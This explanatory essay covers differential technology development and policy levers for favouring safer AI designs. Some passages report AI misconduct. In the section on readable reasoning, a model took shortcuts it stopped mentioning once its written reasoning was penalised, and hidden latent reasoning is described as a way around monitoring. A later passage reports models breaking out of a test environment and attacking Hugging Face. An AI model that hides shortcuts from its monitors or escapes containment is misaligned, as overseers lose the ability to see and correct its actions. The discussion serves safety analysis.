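Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) named this aim differential technological development. Bostrom thought nobody could prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because no ban is perfect. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a little smuggling does little harm, but not for a self-replicating machine that could do fatal damage after a single escape. People have more influence over how quickly each technology develops, and perhaps over the order in which technologies arrive.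 He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors later restated the idea in *Differential technology development*, a working paper addressed to governments and other funders. The principle is to change the relative timing of technologies, because some reduce the risks of others. A safety technology, such as the code locks on American nuclear weapons, modifies the dangerous one. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine, protects people without changing the danger, and a substitute does the same job as the dangerous technology with less risk. According to the published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the approach requires people to be able to foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives.

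### Why the order matters

Anders Sandberg, one of the co-authors, gives the reasoning in a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*. He starts from Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that unless research stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible. If so, the dangerous technologies will arrive anyway, and only their timing can change. Sandberg's example is vaccination, which people could have discovered before they began making long sea voyages. The New World would then have escaped its massive epidemics.

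Suppose a dangerous technology is ten years away and the defence against it is twenty years away, and that each year with the technology but without the defence carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. The risk over the ten-year gap is about 18 percent. If all research ran twice as fast, the gap would last five years and the risk would be about 10 percent. At half speed, the gap would last twenty years and the risk would be about 33 percent. Bringing the defence forward so that it arrives with the dangerous technology would remove this risk, whatever the general speed of research.

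*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a case for faster science overall. New technologies usually start out expensive and get cheaper, so large groups can afford them before small ones can. Faster science therefore gives governments more inventions to defend themselves with that small groups can't yet afford. The argument depends on governments using this lead for defence, and faster science helps little if the danger comes from a government.

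Sandberg points out that speeding up a defence also takes less agreement than stopping a danger. Suppose 20 laboratories could each develop something dangerous, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one develops it is 64 percent. But if 20 funders each independently have only a 20 percent chance of backing a useful defence, the chance that at least one does is 99 percent.

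### Commercial potential can change

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) writes that a lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. He also objects to treating commercial potential as a fixed property of a technology, because public opinion helps to determine it. Public opposition probably stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology, without an outright ban, by making them too expensive to develop.

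Laws can do the same. An American act of 2006 stopped banks and credit card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, though it did not outlaw online gambling itself. Sandberg credits the act with preventing the growth of a market aimed at Americans. He finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people badly want the technology and can make it cheaply in private. Research and commercial sales are easier to discourage than the technology itself, because most researchers and companies obey the law.

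Established industries use these tools too. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy producers lobbied for the ban. Such campaigns often appeal to the public interest.

### Six ways to change a payoff

A *promise to buy in advance* can help when a company has to invest before it can agree on a price. Suppose a vaccine factory costs $300 million and each dose then costs $2 to make. Once the factory exists, a buyer acting for poor countries can offer $2.10 a dose, and the company will do better to accept than to leave the factory idle. A company that expects this will not build the factory. But if donors promise to add $3 to the price of each of the first 100 million doses, the extra $300 million covers the factory. The donors pay nothing if the vaccine fails or no country wants it.

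Around 2010, donors committed $1.5 billion in this way to vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that companies developed three vaccines and that more than 150 million children received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. That is about $2,100 from the donors per life saved. The true cost per life is higher, because the countries and their other donors also paid part of the price, and some of these children would have been vaccinated anyway. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews, recommends further checks on the estimates.

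The commitment is also weak evidence that such promises can make a distant invention arrive sooner. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in rich countries since 2000, so the harder task was getting suitable versions made in large numbers for poor countries. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2022) concludes that the best design depends heavily on how far along the product is.

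A *prize* goes to whoever succeeds, so the funder does not have to guess which team is best. In 2004 DARPA, the American defence research agency formerly called ARPA, offered $1 million for a driverless car that could cross 142 miles of desert. The best entry travelled about 7 miles. The next year DARPA doubled the prize, and five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. The leader of the winning Stanford team later started Google's driverless car project. But teams have to cover their own costs until they win, so a prize works best when they have patrons or the experiments are cheap.

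*Public procurement* gives a new product a customer who will accept a high price. In 1962 the American government bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American firms made, at about $50 each. By 1968 the average price had fallen to just over $2, and most sales were to private buyers.

*Subsidies for early users* do the same with many small customers, such as the Japanese households that put solar panels on their roofs. The government can lower the subsidy as the product gets cheaper.

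Accepting earlier evidence of benefit shortens the wait for revenue, as accepting blood counts did for leukaemia drugs. This costs the government little, but the early measurement has to predict the real benefit.

*Taxes and liability* reduce what the rival can earn. Governments have also limited liability to help a technology, as the United States did for nuclear power when it capped what operators would have to pay after an accident.

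### What it costs to reverse the order

In the invented example of two routes, A needed 100 units of effort and received 5 a year, while B needed 200 but had a budget that started at 5 and grew by 20 percent a year. B arrived eight years before A. Now suppose A is the safe route, B is the dangerous one, and a donor wants A to arrive at the same time as B.

The table shows how much this costs if B already has more revenue when the donor gets involved. In every row, A has 100 units of work left and B has 200. The last column assumes that rushing is wasteful, so doubling A's pace takes four times the money.

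| B's yearly budget at the start | B finishes after (years) | Total help A needs | Total help if rushing is wasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.1 | 40 | 106 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 56 | 182 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 70 | 302 |
| 40 | 3.8 | 81 | 507 |

If money always buys progress at the same rate, the donor's total spending only doubles from the first row to the last, but the yearly rate rises from 3 units to 21. If rushing is wasteful, which is closer to how crash programmes go, the total rises almost fivefold. The donor can save a great deal by acting before the dangerous route has customers.

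Giving A some customers of its own may be cheaper than paying for its research. In the first row, A would also tie with B if its budget grew by about 9 percent a year, and the donor would only have to pay for whatever started that growth. A tax on B's products could also produce a tie, without any grant to A, if it cut B's growth to 6.8 percent a year. But the tie would then come after 20 years instead of 12, so everyone would get the capability eight years later.

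Money may not be enough if the best researchers want to work on the leading technology. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans models two competing technologies. Scientists split evenly between them while they are level. Once one pulls ahead, more than half choose it, even though scientists and customers can switch freely, because it can earn more whether or not the other catches up.

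### When nobody knows which route is harmful

Favouring the safe route requires knowing which route is safe. Around 1930 the American chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues introduced freon as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases in refrigerators, but it turned out to destroy ozone. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military use for it. American engineers later used it for the stealth bomber.

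Nielsen considers this a major problem for funders. A missile shield may tempt its owner to strike first, even though it looks defensive. Bostrom's own paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting early because it could help against other dangers. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify it that way. Sandberg replies that prediction is sometimes possible, especially when the danger follows from the technology's defining feature. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists knew that it would be far more destructive than an ordinary bomb.

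Gans asks what a regulator should do without such knowledge. In his model, technologies A and B have equal and independent chances of being harmful, each at most one half, and people can find out whether a technology is harmful only by using it. If everybody uses A for a while without harm, A is safe, but the chance that an unused B is harmful doesn't change. So if B is the proposed safer substitute, people know less about it only because they haven't used it.

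Suppose that each successful round of research adds 10 to a technology's value, and that being harmful subtracts 15. After one successful round, A turns out to be harmful, so using it would lose 5. A second successful round would raise its value to 20 − 15 = 5. B is untried, and its expected value after one successful round would be 10 minus 15 times the chance that it is also harmful. If that chance is above one third, B's expected value is below 5, and society does better to put more scientists on A, even though A is known to be harmful.

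Gans then ranks four policies toward a technology that has proved harmful:

- A ban on research does worst, because people go on using the existing version and nobody can improve it enough to justify the harm.
- A ban on use at least prevents the harm.
- A tax equal to the harm does as well or better, because it leaves room for an improved version that is worth having.
- Liability after the event does best, or at least as well as the tax. In his comparison the government can tax only a technology that has already caused harm, so users of the untested one ignore its risks. Under liability, they have to consider that they may one day pay for them.

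This ranking holds for moderate harms. If the harm in the example were above 20, even the improved version would not be worth using, and Gans accepts that the case for bans would then be stronger. Liability also stops working properly when the damage is more than a company can pay. The dangers that most worried Bostrom exceed both limits, and learning about them through use would be too dangerous. Gans notes that if laboratory research can reveal harm before anyone uses the technology, there is more reason for caution and for funding that research.

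A newer model allows for learning by waiting as well as by use. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a company that can expand a technology but never shrink it again, and that bears less of the harm or gets more of the gain than society does. They prove that a regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the company may expand in each period and adjusting the cap as news comes in. The regulator does not need to know what the company has learned privately, and a company that expands more slowly than the cap allows does no damage, because it keeps the option of stopping.

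Such a cap also allows more time for protective measures, which Koh and Sanguanmoo add in an extension of their model. For an irreversible danger, their model seems a better guide than Gans's ranking. But it has one company and one regulator able to enforce the cap, and a technology that several countries are racing to develop has neither.

### Substitutes that cost more

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who doubted that policy made solar power cheap, also objects more broadly to building safer substitutes. He argues that the people who benefit from a harmful technology will not give it up for something slightly worse, and that supporters of substitutes overestimate their influence, partly because the strategy sounds attractive. He thinks reducing the harm directly or restricting the technology usually works better. Plastic billiard balls saved elephants, but he thinks they succeeded because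 they were far cheaper than ivory.

The history of Midgley's two best-known inventions, freon and leaded petrol, counts against this. Gans points out that the replacements for both cost more at the time. Governments pushed industry to adopt them anyway, and the prospect of regulation had already stimulated research to improve them. Developing replacements also helped governments restrict the old products, since a ban on refrigerants would have been much harder to pass if nobody had another way to keep food cold.

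The size of the cost gap also matters, and so does whether it lasts. If a substitute costs 20 percent more than its rival and gets 20 percent cheaper with each doubling of total output, one doubling is enough to close the gap, provided the rival's price stays the same. If it costs three times as much, closing the gap takes five doublings, or 32 times the original output, and somebody has to pay for most of that output.

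Gietelink Oldenziel's objection is therefore strongest where the substitute will always be worse and no authority can make everyone switch. Reducing the harm directly is also better when a simple addition achieves most of the reduction, as seat belts do in cars. His objection is weakest where producing the substitute will make it as good as its rival, or where a government can tax or ban the rival once people have something else to use.

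### When help reaches the dangerous route

Support for a safe technology may also help its dangerous rival, through technology coupling. *Existential Risks* contains an early example, in which Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology but noted that nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy a human brain into a computer. Anyone who wanted superintelligence to come from copied brains might therefore have to accept the dangers of nanotechnology first.

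A leak of this kind does not always defeat the purpose, because a well-funded, fast-moving rival technology gains little time from research done on another. In the invented race, suppose that the donor has brought A level with B and then pays for one more unit of work on A. A is progressing at about 8 units a year, so it finishes six weeks sooner. B is progressing at about 45 units a year by the end, so even if it gets the full benefit of that unit, it finishes only about eight days sooner.

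The leak is much more dangerous when the rival lacks an idea, because a single published result may be worth years of spending. Brain-inspired AI, the by-product that Bostrom feared from emulation research, would be an example. Its developers could raise plenty of money, but they would need to know how the brain learns, which emulation researchers also have to find out.

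## Steering AI toward safer designs

Subsidies, taxes and promises to buy affect technologies that somebody is trying to sell. Brain-inspired AI would sell well if it worked, but it might become dangerous before anyone had sold it, and AI researchers disagree about how likely that is. If developers have to sell earlier versions before they can build powerful AI, a safer design that sells early could get ahead, and governments would have time to influence which design wins. Otherwise, most of those policies won't affect which design wins.

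### Three views of the road to powerful AI

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks versions that earn money will probably come first. His premises in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) are that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, and that an AI slightly worse than superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) would still be enormously valuable. Many companies are looking for useful products, so one of them should build and sell the worse version first.

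Christiano also proposed a test. If he is right, world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. It now grows 2.8 percent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take 19 percent annual growth. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he put the chance of a sudden jump at about one in three.

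Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, accepts that there will be earlier versions but doubts that they will matter. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, he pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the pile was almost big enough but still useless. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these were not slower versions of their aeroplane. Chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world.

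Steady progress can still look sudden. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI's IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while going from 66 to 200 changes society completely.

Yudkowsky gives further reasons why a nearly superintelligent AI might earn little. Regulators may keep its products off the market. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly helps if the delay now comes from other steps. An AI that can redesign itself may also pass through the intermediate stages too quickly for anyone to make money from them. Christiano replies that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is excellent at it. He also thinks chimpanzees are a poor guide, because evolution was not selecting them for their ability to build things, whereas companies will select AI for that ability.

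The histories of other technologies support both. Gliders and nearly working fusion reactors earned almost nothing, while rough translations and driver assistance sold well.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argued in 2025 that large language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a different method, closer to how the brain learns, will. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, looks much the same throughout, and its design has to fit into a fairly small genome. He infers that it runs a reasonably simple learning method that nobody has worked out yet. Language models become useful quickly because they imitate what people have written, but a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. Such a program plays badly for a long time, but once it reaches the level of a good human player,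 it needs little extra work to go far beyond it.

A new method of this kind would also have trouble finding customers, because language models can already do so much that nobody would pay for a rival until it did something they could not. Byrnes thinks that by then it might be zero to two years from superintelligence, with at most 30 person-years of research still to do. He guesses that a human-level system could be trained on a single gaming graphics card, which would let tens of thousands of groups build one. If he is right, the most dangerous route would earn almost nothing along the way, and might not produce anything to sell until its final step.

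### What has happened since 2022

Christiano's second premise has held up well. AI that falls short of superintelligence has become extremely valuable. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* estimates that people and companies pay almost $10 billion a month to use Claude and GPT models, about a thousandth of the world economy, and that this revenue has been tripling each year.

Christiano's test is still open because world output has not yet doubled within four years or within one. If AI revenue kept growing at that rate, it would match today's world economy in about six more years, though Epoch AI itself calls this projection naive. If superintelligence arrives within two or three years, Christiano could turn out to be right that AI would first go through a stage of earning money, but wrong about the doubling. The earning stage is what matters for which design gets ahead.

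Regulation has slowed some products, such as driverless cars, but not the ones that mattered most. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* notes that about a billion people were using chatbots every week some three years after ChatGPT launched. No regulator had to approve them first. Products with obvious limitations persuaded companies to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, although Yudkowsky had also expected that slightly worse AI would not persuade a company to invest heavily. A sudden jump could still come later, since a long series of successful products is little evidence of how far the next one will go.

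Of Byrnes's views, the one about language models has held up worst. He expected them to be limited roughly to existing human knowledge. But developers now also train them on problems with checkable answers. The model tries many solutions, a program marks them, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones, even if no person ever wrote it down. Byrnes gave the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, as an example of a problem that might stay unsolved however much money people spent on it, but a proof found with AI settled it in November 2026.

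His own standard is higher. He wants to see an AI found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, and language models still mostly work inside companies that people run. His guess about the graphics card looks doubtful. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing each one as a single byte would take 100 terabytes, or the memory of about 3,000 gaming cards. A computer might store the same knowledge far more compactly, but nobody has shown how. Neuroscientists have also been looking for the brain's learning method for decades, so there is no particular reason to expect it soon. Somebody may still find it, perhaps with a language model's help.

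### Companies with customers and laboratories without

The companies behind the two best-known families of models have grown very fast. OpenAI expected just over $13 billion in revenue for 2025, and Anthropic expected about $4.7 billion (Lee, *17 predictions for AI in 2026*). Anthropic then took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*) and another $17 billion in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

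OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that this was no higher than two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's target. Multiplying Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by four gives $68 billion, so together the two companies earn about $118 billion a year. Professional forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of 2026. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), counted $100 billion by July.

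The table compares them with three organisations that began without customers. Yann LeCun founded the company AMI Labs after leaving Meta, and Yoshua Bengio started the nonprofit LawZero. Both men are pioneers of neural networks.

| Developer | Money from customers | Money from investors or donors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17 billion from July to September 2026 | $81 billion from its stock market debut in November |
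| OpenAI | About $50 billion a year | Trying to raise $20 billion more |
| Safe Superintelligence | None as of July 2026 | $7 billion, then a reported $5 billion from Nvidia |
| AMI Labs | None at launch | About $1 billion in March 2026 |
| LawZero | None at launch | About $30 million in 2025 |

Even companies that have customers do not earn enough from them to cover all their costs. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mostly because computing capacity at short notice is so expensive. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in its latest quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). But revenue also helps persuade investors. On the stock market, Anthropic raised nearly five times its revenue for the previous quarter, and Nolan reports that it has committed to spending about $895 billion, mainly on computing. OpenAI,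 by contrast, has had trouble raising its $20 billion, and Forlini suggests that slower growth may be one reason.

Yu (2026) reports in *Nvidia Spent $5 Billion on Ilya Sutskever* that Safe Superintelligence (SSI) planned to go straight to safe superintelligence without releasing anything on the way, so that short-term commercial pressure would not distract it. Ilya Sutskever, one of the researchers behind the Toronto image network and later OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in 2024. He thinks that making today's models bigger is bringing smaller returns, and that these models are much worse than people at applying what they know to unfamiliar situations. He also thinks AI has returned to an age of research, in which new ideas matter more than scale.

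The Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026) reports in *Huang Bets Heavily on Ilya* that investors have backed this plan with a total of $7 billion, and that only 33 people on LinkedIn listed SSI as their employer. The deal with Nvidia should increase SSI's computing power tenfold within a year, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. Nvidia earns most of its money by selling chips to companies that build and run today's AI models, so those companies' customers are indirectly helping to pay for a laboratory that hopes to make the models obsolete.

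Outsiders can't check whether SSI's method is safer than anyone else's, because they don't know what it is. Jiqizhixin's *Is Ilya's New Model Coming?* (2026) reported in late August that SSI had published no research in its two years. It also described a post by a partner at one of SSI's investors, who had been given access to an unnamed model and called it the most important release of the year. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) also suggested that a product might be close.

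LeCun's company builds *world models*, programs that learn to predict how a physical scene will change in response to an action. Before he left Meta, his colleagues there trained one on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. It usually succeeded at picking up and moving objects it had never seen. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, works on a related idea and already sells a tool, available since November 2025, that makes three-dimensional scenes for games and films.

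SSI's $12 billion is less than Anthropic's customers paid it in three months. That leaves SSI far behind if progress depends mainly on computing power, but $12 billion is plenty if a missing idea matters more, as it did for the Wrights.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues describe a safer design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They believe the danger comes mainly from agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions. Their alternative, Scientist AI, only answers questions. One part proposes explanations for what the system has observed, and another weighs those explanations to give the probability that a statement is true.

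Suppose ten websites claim that a pill cures migraine. A program that imitates text is likely to repeat the claim. Scientist AI is supposed to consider why the websites make it. The pill may work, or its manufacturer may have written all ten pages. Scientist AI would then estimate the probability that the pill works, without trying to please whoever asked.

Developers of AI that gives opinions but doesn't act lose many sales, because many customers want AI to finish a job for them. A company that can hire an agent to write and test its software will not pay as much for a program that only gives opinions about the code. Scientists might buy such a program to choose between hypotheses, but the most promising early product is probably a guardrail for other companies' agents. The guardrail estimates the chance that an agent's planned action will do harm and blocks the action if that chance is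 too high.

Suppose that one in 10,000 of an AI agent's actions is harmful, and that a guardrail stops 99 percent of harmful actions and 1 percent of harmless ones. For every 10,000 actions, staff have to review about 100 false alarms. If each review costs $10, the agent's owner pays about $1,000 to prevent roughly one harmful action. That is a bargain if the harm would cost the owner $50,000. But if the owner would bear only $500 of that cost and other people the rest, a company that cares only about profit will not buy the guardrail.

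Work on a guardrail would transfer well to the rest of Scientist AI, since both need the same honest probabilities. Unfortunately, it would also transfer to agents. A short program could repeatedly query Scientist AI for the action most likely to achieve some goal and carry out each answer, creating an agent with an excellent understanding of the world. The design is therefore safer only if its users choose not to convert it into an agent or somebody prevents them from doing so.

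### Reasoning that people can read

Many of today's models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model plans to cheat on a task, the plan often appears in this text, where a person or another program can catch it. Researchers from several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, jointly argued in 2025 that this monitoring is a valuable safety measure and could easily be lost.

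The alternative is to let the model reason in its internal numbers without turning them into words. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments conveys at most about 17 bits of information (log₂ 100,000) each time it writes one. If its internal state consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, it could pass on up to 65,536 bits instead, almost 4,000 times as much. Much of that capacity would probably go unused, but developers are interested because the potential gain is so large. Researchers at Meta built a small model of this kind in 2024. It did better than a model that reasoned in writing on some logic problems, but not on school mathematics.

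Readable reasoning has a great advantage over most safer designs because it is already part of products that sell. Developers also find it useful for finding mistakes, and every improvement to a model that reasons in writing carries over fully to the safer design. So far, developers seem to lose very little performance by using it, but that loss could grow suddenly if someone gets hidden reasoning to work much better.

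Training can also make a model's written reasoning misleading while leaving it readable. Google describes an accident of this kind in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, which would have looked like a success to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

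Penalising what a model writes while reasoning can teach it to work honestly, but it can also teach it to leave dishonest work out of the text, which may be easier to learn. Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not do this. A company under commercial pressure might still be tempted, because long reasoning costs money to generate and customers may prefer it short and reassuring. Readable reasoning can therefore sell well and still lose its value for safety, unless somebody checks that it matches what the model does.

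### Narrow and verified systems

A narrow AI system does one job. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins but can't write an email or plan a cyberattack. Such systems have customers from the start and are usually cheap to run. Being limited to one job makes them safer, but even a hundred of them wouldn't satisfy someone who wants a general assistant. General models have also overtaken specialized ones at translation.

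Narrow tools may still help by making people more capable before more powerful AI arrives. Forethought suggests speeding up AI for forecasting, checking information and reaching agreements, so that people are better at handling later dangers. Companies and governments facing difficult decisions might buy such tools. Forethought's case depends on the tools having time to spread, which it considers likely because technology seldom advances in large jumps. They would have less time in Byrnes's scenario, though tools already in use would still help.

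In formal verification, an engineer writes down exactly what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that it will do so for every possible input. A proof can guarantee that a hospital pump will never deliver more than 5 millilitres an hour, as long as the pump itself works as described, whereas a program that has passed a million tests could still fail the next one. seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years to verify. AI can now write many such proofs, so the labour required is falling quickly.

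Makers of aircraft, medical devices and banking software already have reasons to buy verified programs. Better proofs would also protect computers against attacks by AI. But verification needs a precise rule, and nobody knows how to write one for "do not harm anyone". Nobody can prove much about the general behaviour of a network with hundreds of billions of parameters, either. Most of the work therefore applies to the software around a powerful AI, such as the program that limits which files it can open, and very little applies to the AI itself.

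### Can a safer design compete?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that anyone can steer AI away from agents and today's generative models toward something fundamentally safer. He thinks it would be very hard to make such an alternative competitive enough, and that other ways of reducing the danger are more likely to work. He holds this view without assuming that powerful AI will simply be a larger version of today's models.

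The revenue figures support him. If the leading design's revenue triples every year and a safer design starts with 1 percent as much, the safer design's revenue would have to grow almost 14-fold every year to catch up in three years. A donor could not make up the difference either. Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter was about $185 million, six times what LawZero had at its launch.

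The best reply is that a safer design does not have to replace the leading one. It can be a modification that gives up little. If the value of the best AI triples every year, a design that gives up a fraction c of that value is behind by

ln(1 / (1 − c)) / ln 3

years. Giving up 10 percent puts a company five weeks behind, and giving up half puts it almost eight months behind. At 90 percent the delay is more than two years. Few companies would accept two years, but many things delay a product by five weeks, and some customers would wait that long for a system they could trust. Readable reasoning is probably at the cheap end of this scale, and a guardrail may be too. Scientist AI as a complete substitute for agents is probably at the other end.

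A second reply is that the leading design may change anyway. If Sutskever is right that today's approach is nearing its limits, the next one is not yet settled, and Nvidia's investment suggests that an alternative without revenue can attract serious money. Several new methods are possible, and some may be safer than others, but it is hard to tell which in time. Byrnes complains that researchers trying to build something more powerful than language models often describe their work as more controllable or robust, and sincerely believe it. A donor trying to fund a safer alternative could therefore fund a more dangerous one.

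Greenblatt's objection therefore seems right about replacing the leading design entirely, at least while revenue keeps growing so fast. It is a much weaker objection to making small changes to that design.

### Who would respond to which lever

*Procurement* would help small suppliers most. A government contract worth $1 billion a year would add only 2 percent to OpenAI's revenue, but it would be more than 30 times what LawZero started with. It would have little effect on SSI, which was not trying to sell anything. A defence ministry or health service could use such a contract to create a market for independent guardrails or verified software. It could also require readable reasoning from large suppliers, though this would have little influence on them unless other big customers did the same. Orders can also settle a design too early, as may have happened with the submarine reactor, so the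 buyer should specify the protection it wants and leave the method open.

*Liability* for the full $50,000 would make the guardrail in the example worth buying for the company that owns the agent. Liability works best on companies with a lot to lose. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and a source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion. A small laboratory could go bankrupt instead of paying, and no company could pay for a worldwide catastrophe, so liability needs insurance requirements or other rules alongside it.

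*Required testing* could lower the relative cost of a safer design. If testers accept readable reasoning as part of the evidence, a model that reasons in writing can reach customers sooner than one whose reasoning is hidden, much as blood counts shortened the wait for leukaemia drugs. The testers would have to check for silent shortcuts like those in Google's accident. Waiting also costs a company less if all its competitors have to wait too. A $10 million testing fee would be 0.02 percent of OpenAI's yearly revenue but a third of LawZero's initial funding, so governments may have to pay for small developers' tests.

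Tests before release would also come too late for some accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Yu. One of them was a more powerful model that OpenAI had not yet released. Rules that apply from a model's first use inside a company would cover both such a case and SSI.

Such a rule would not reach the people Byrnes worries about, who might be working with a few graphics cards on a project that nobody takes seriously. He recommends working out how to control and test brain-like AI now, while that kind of AI still looks irrelevant. This research has no customers, so a patron would have to pay for it.
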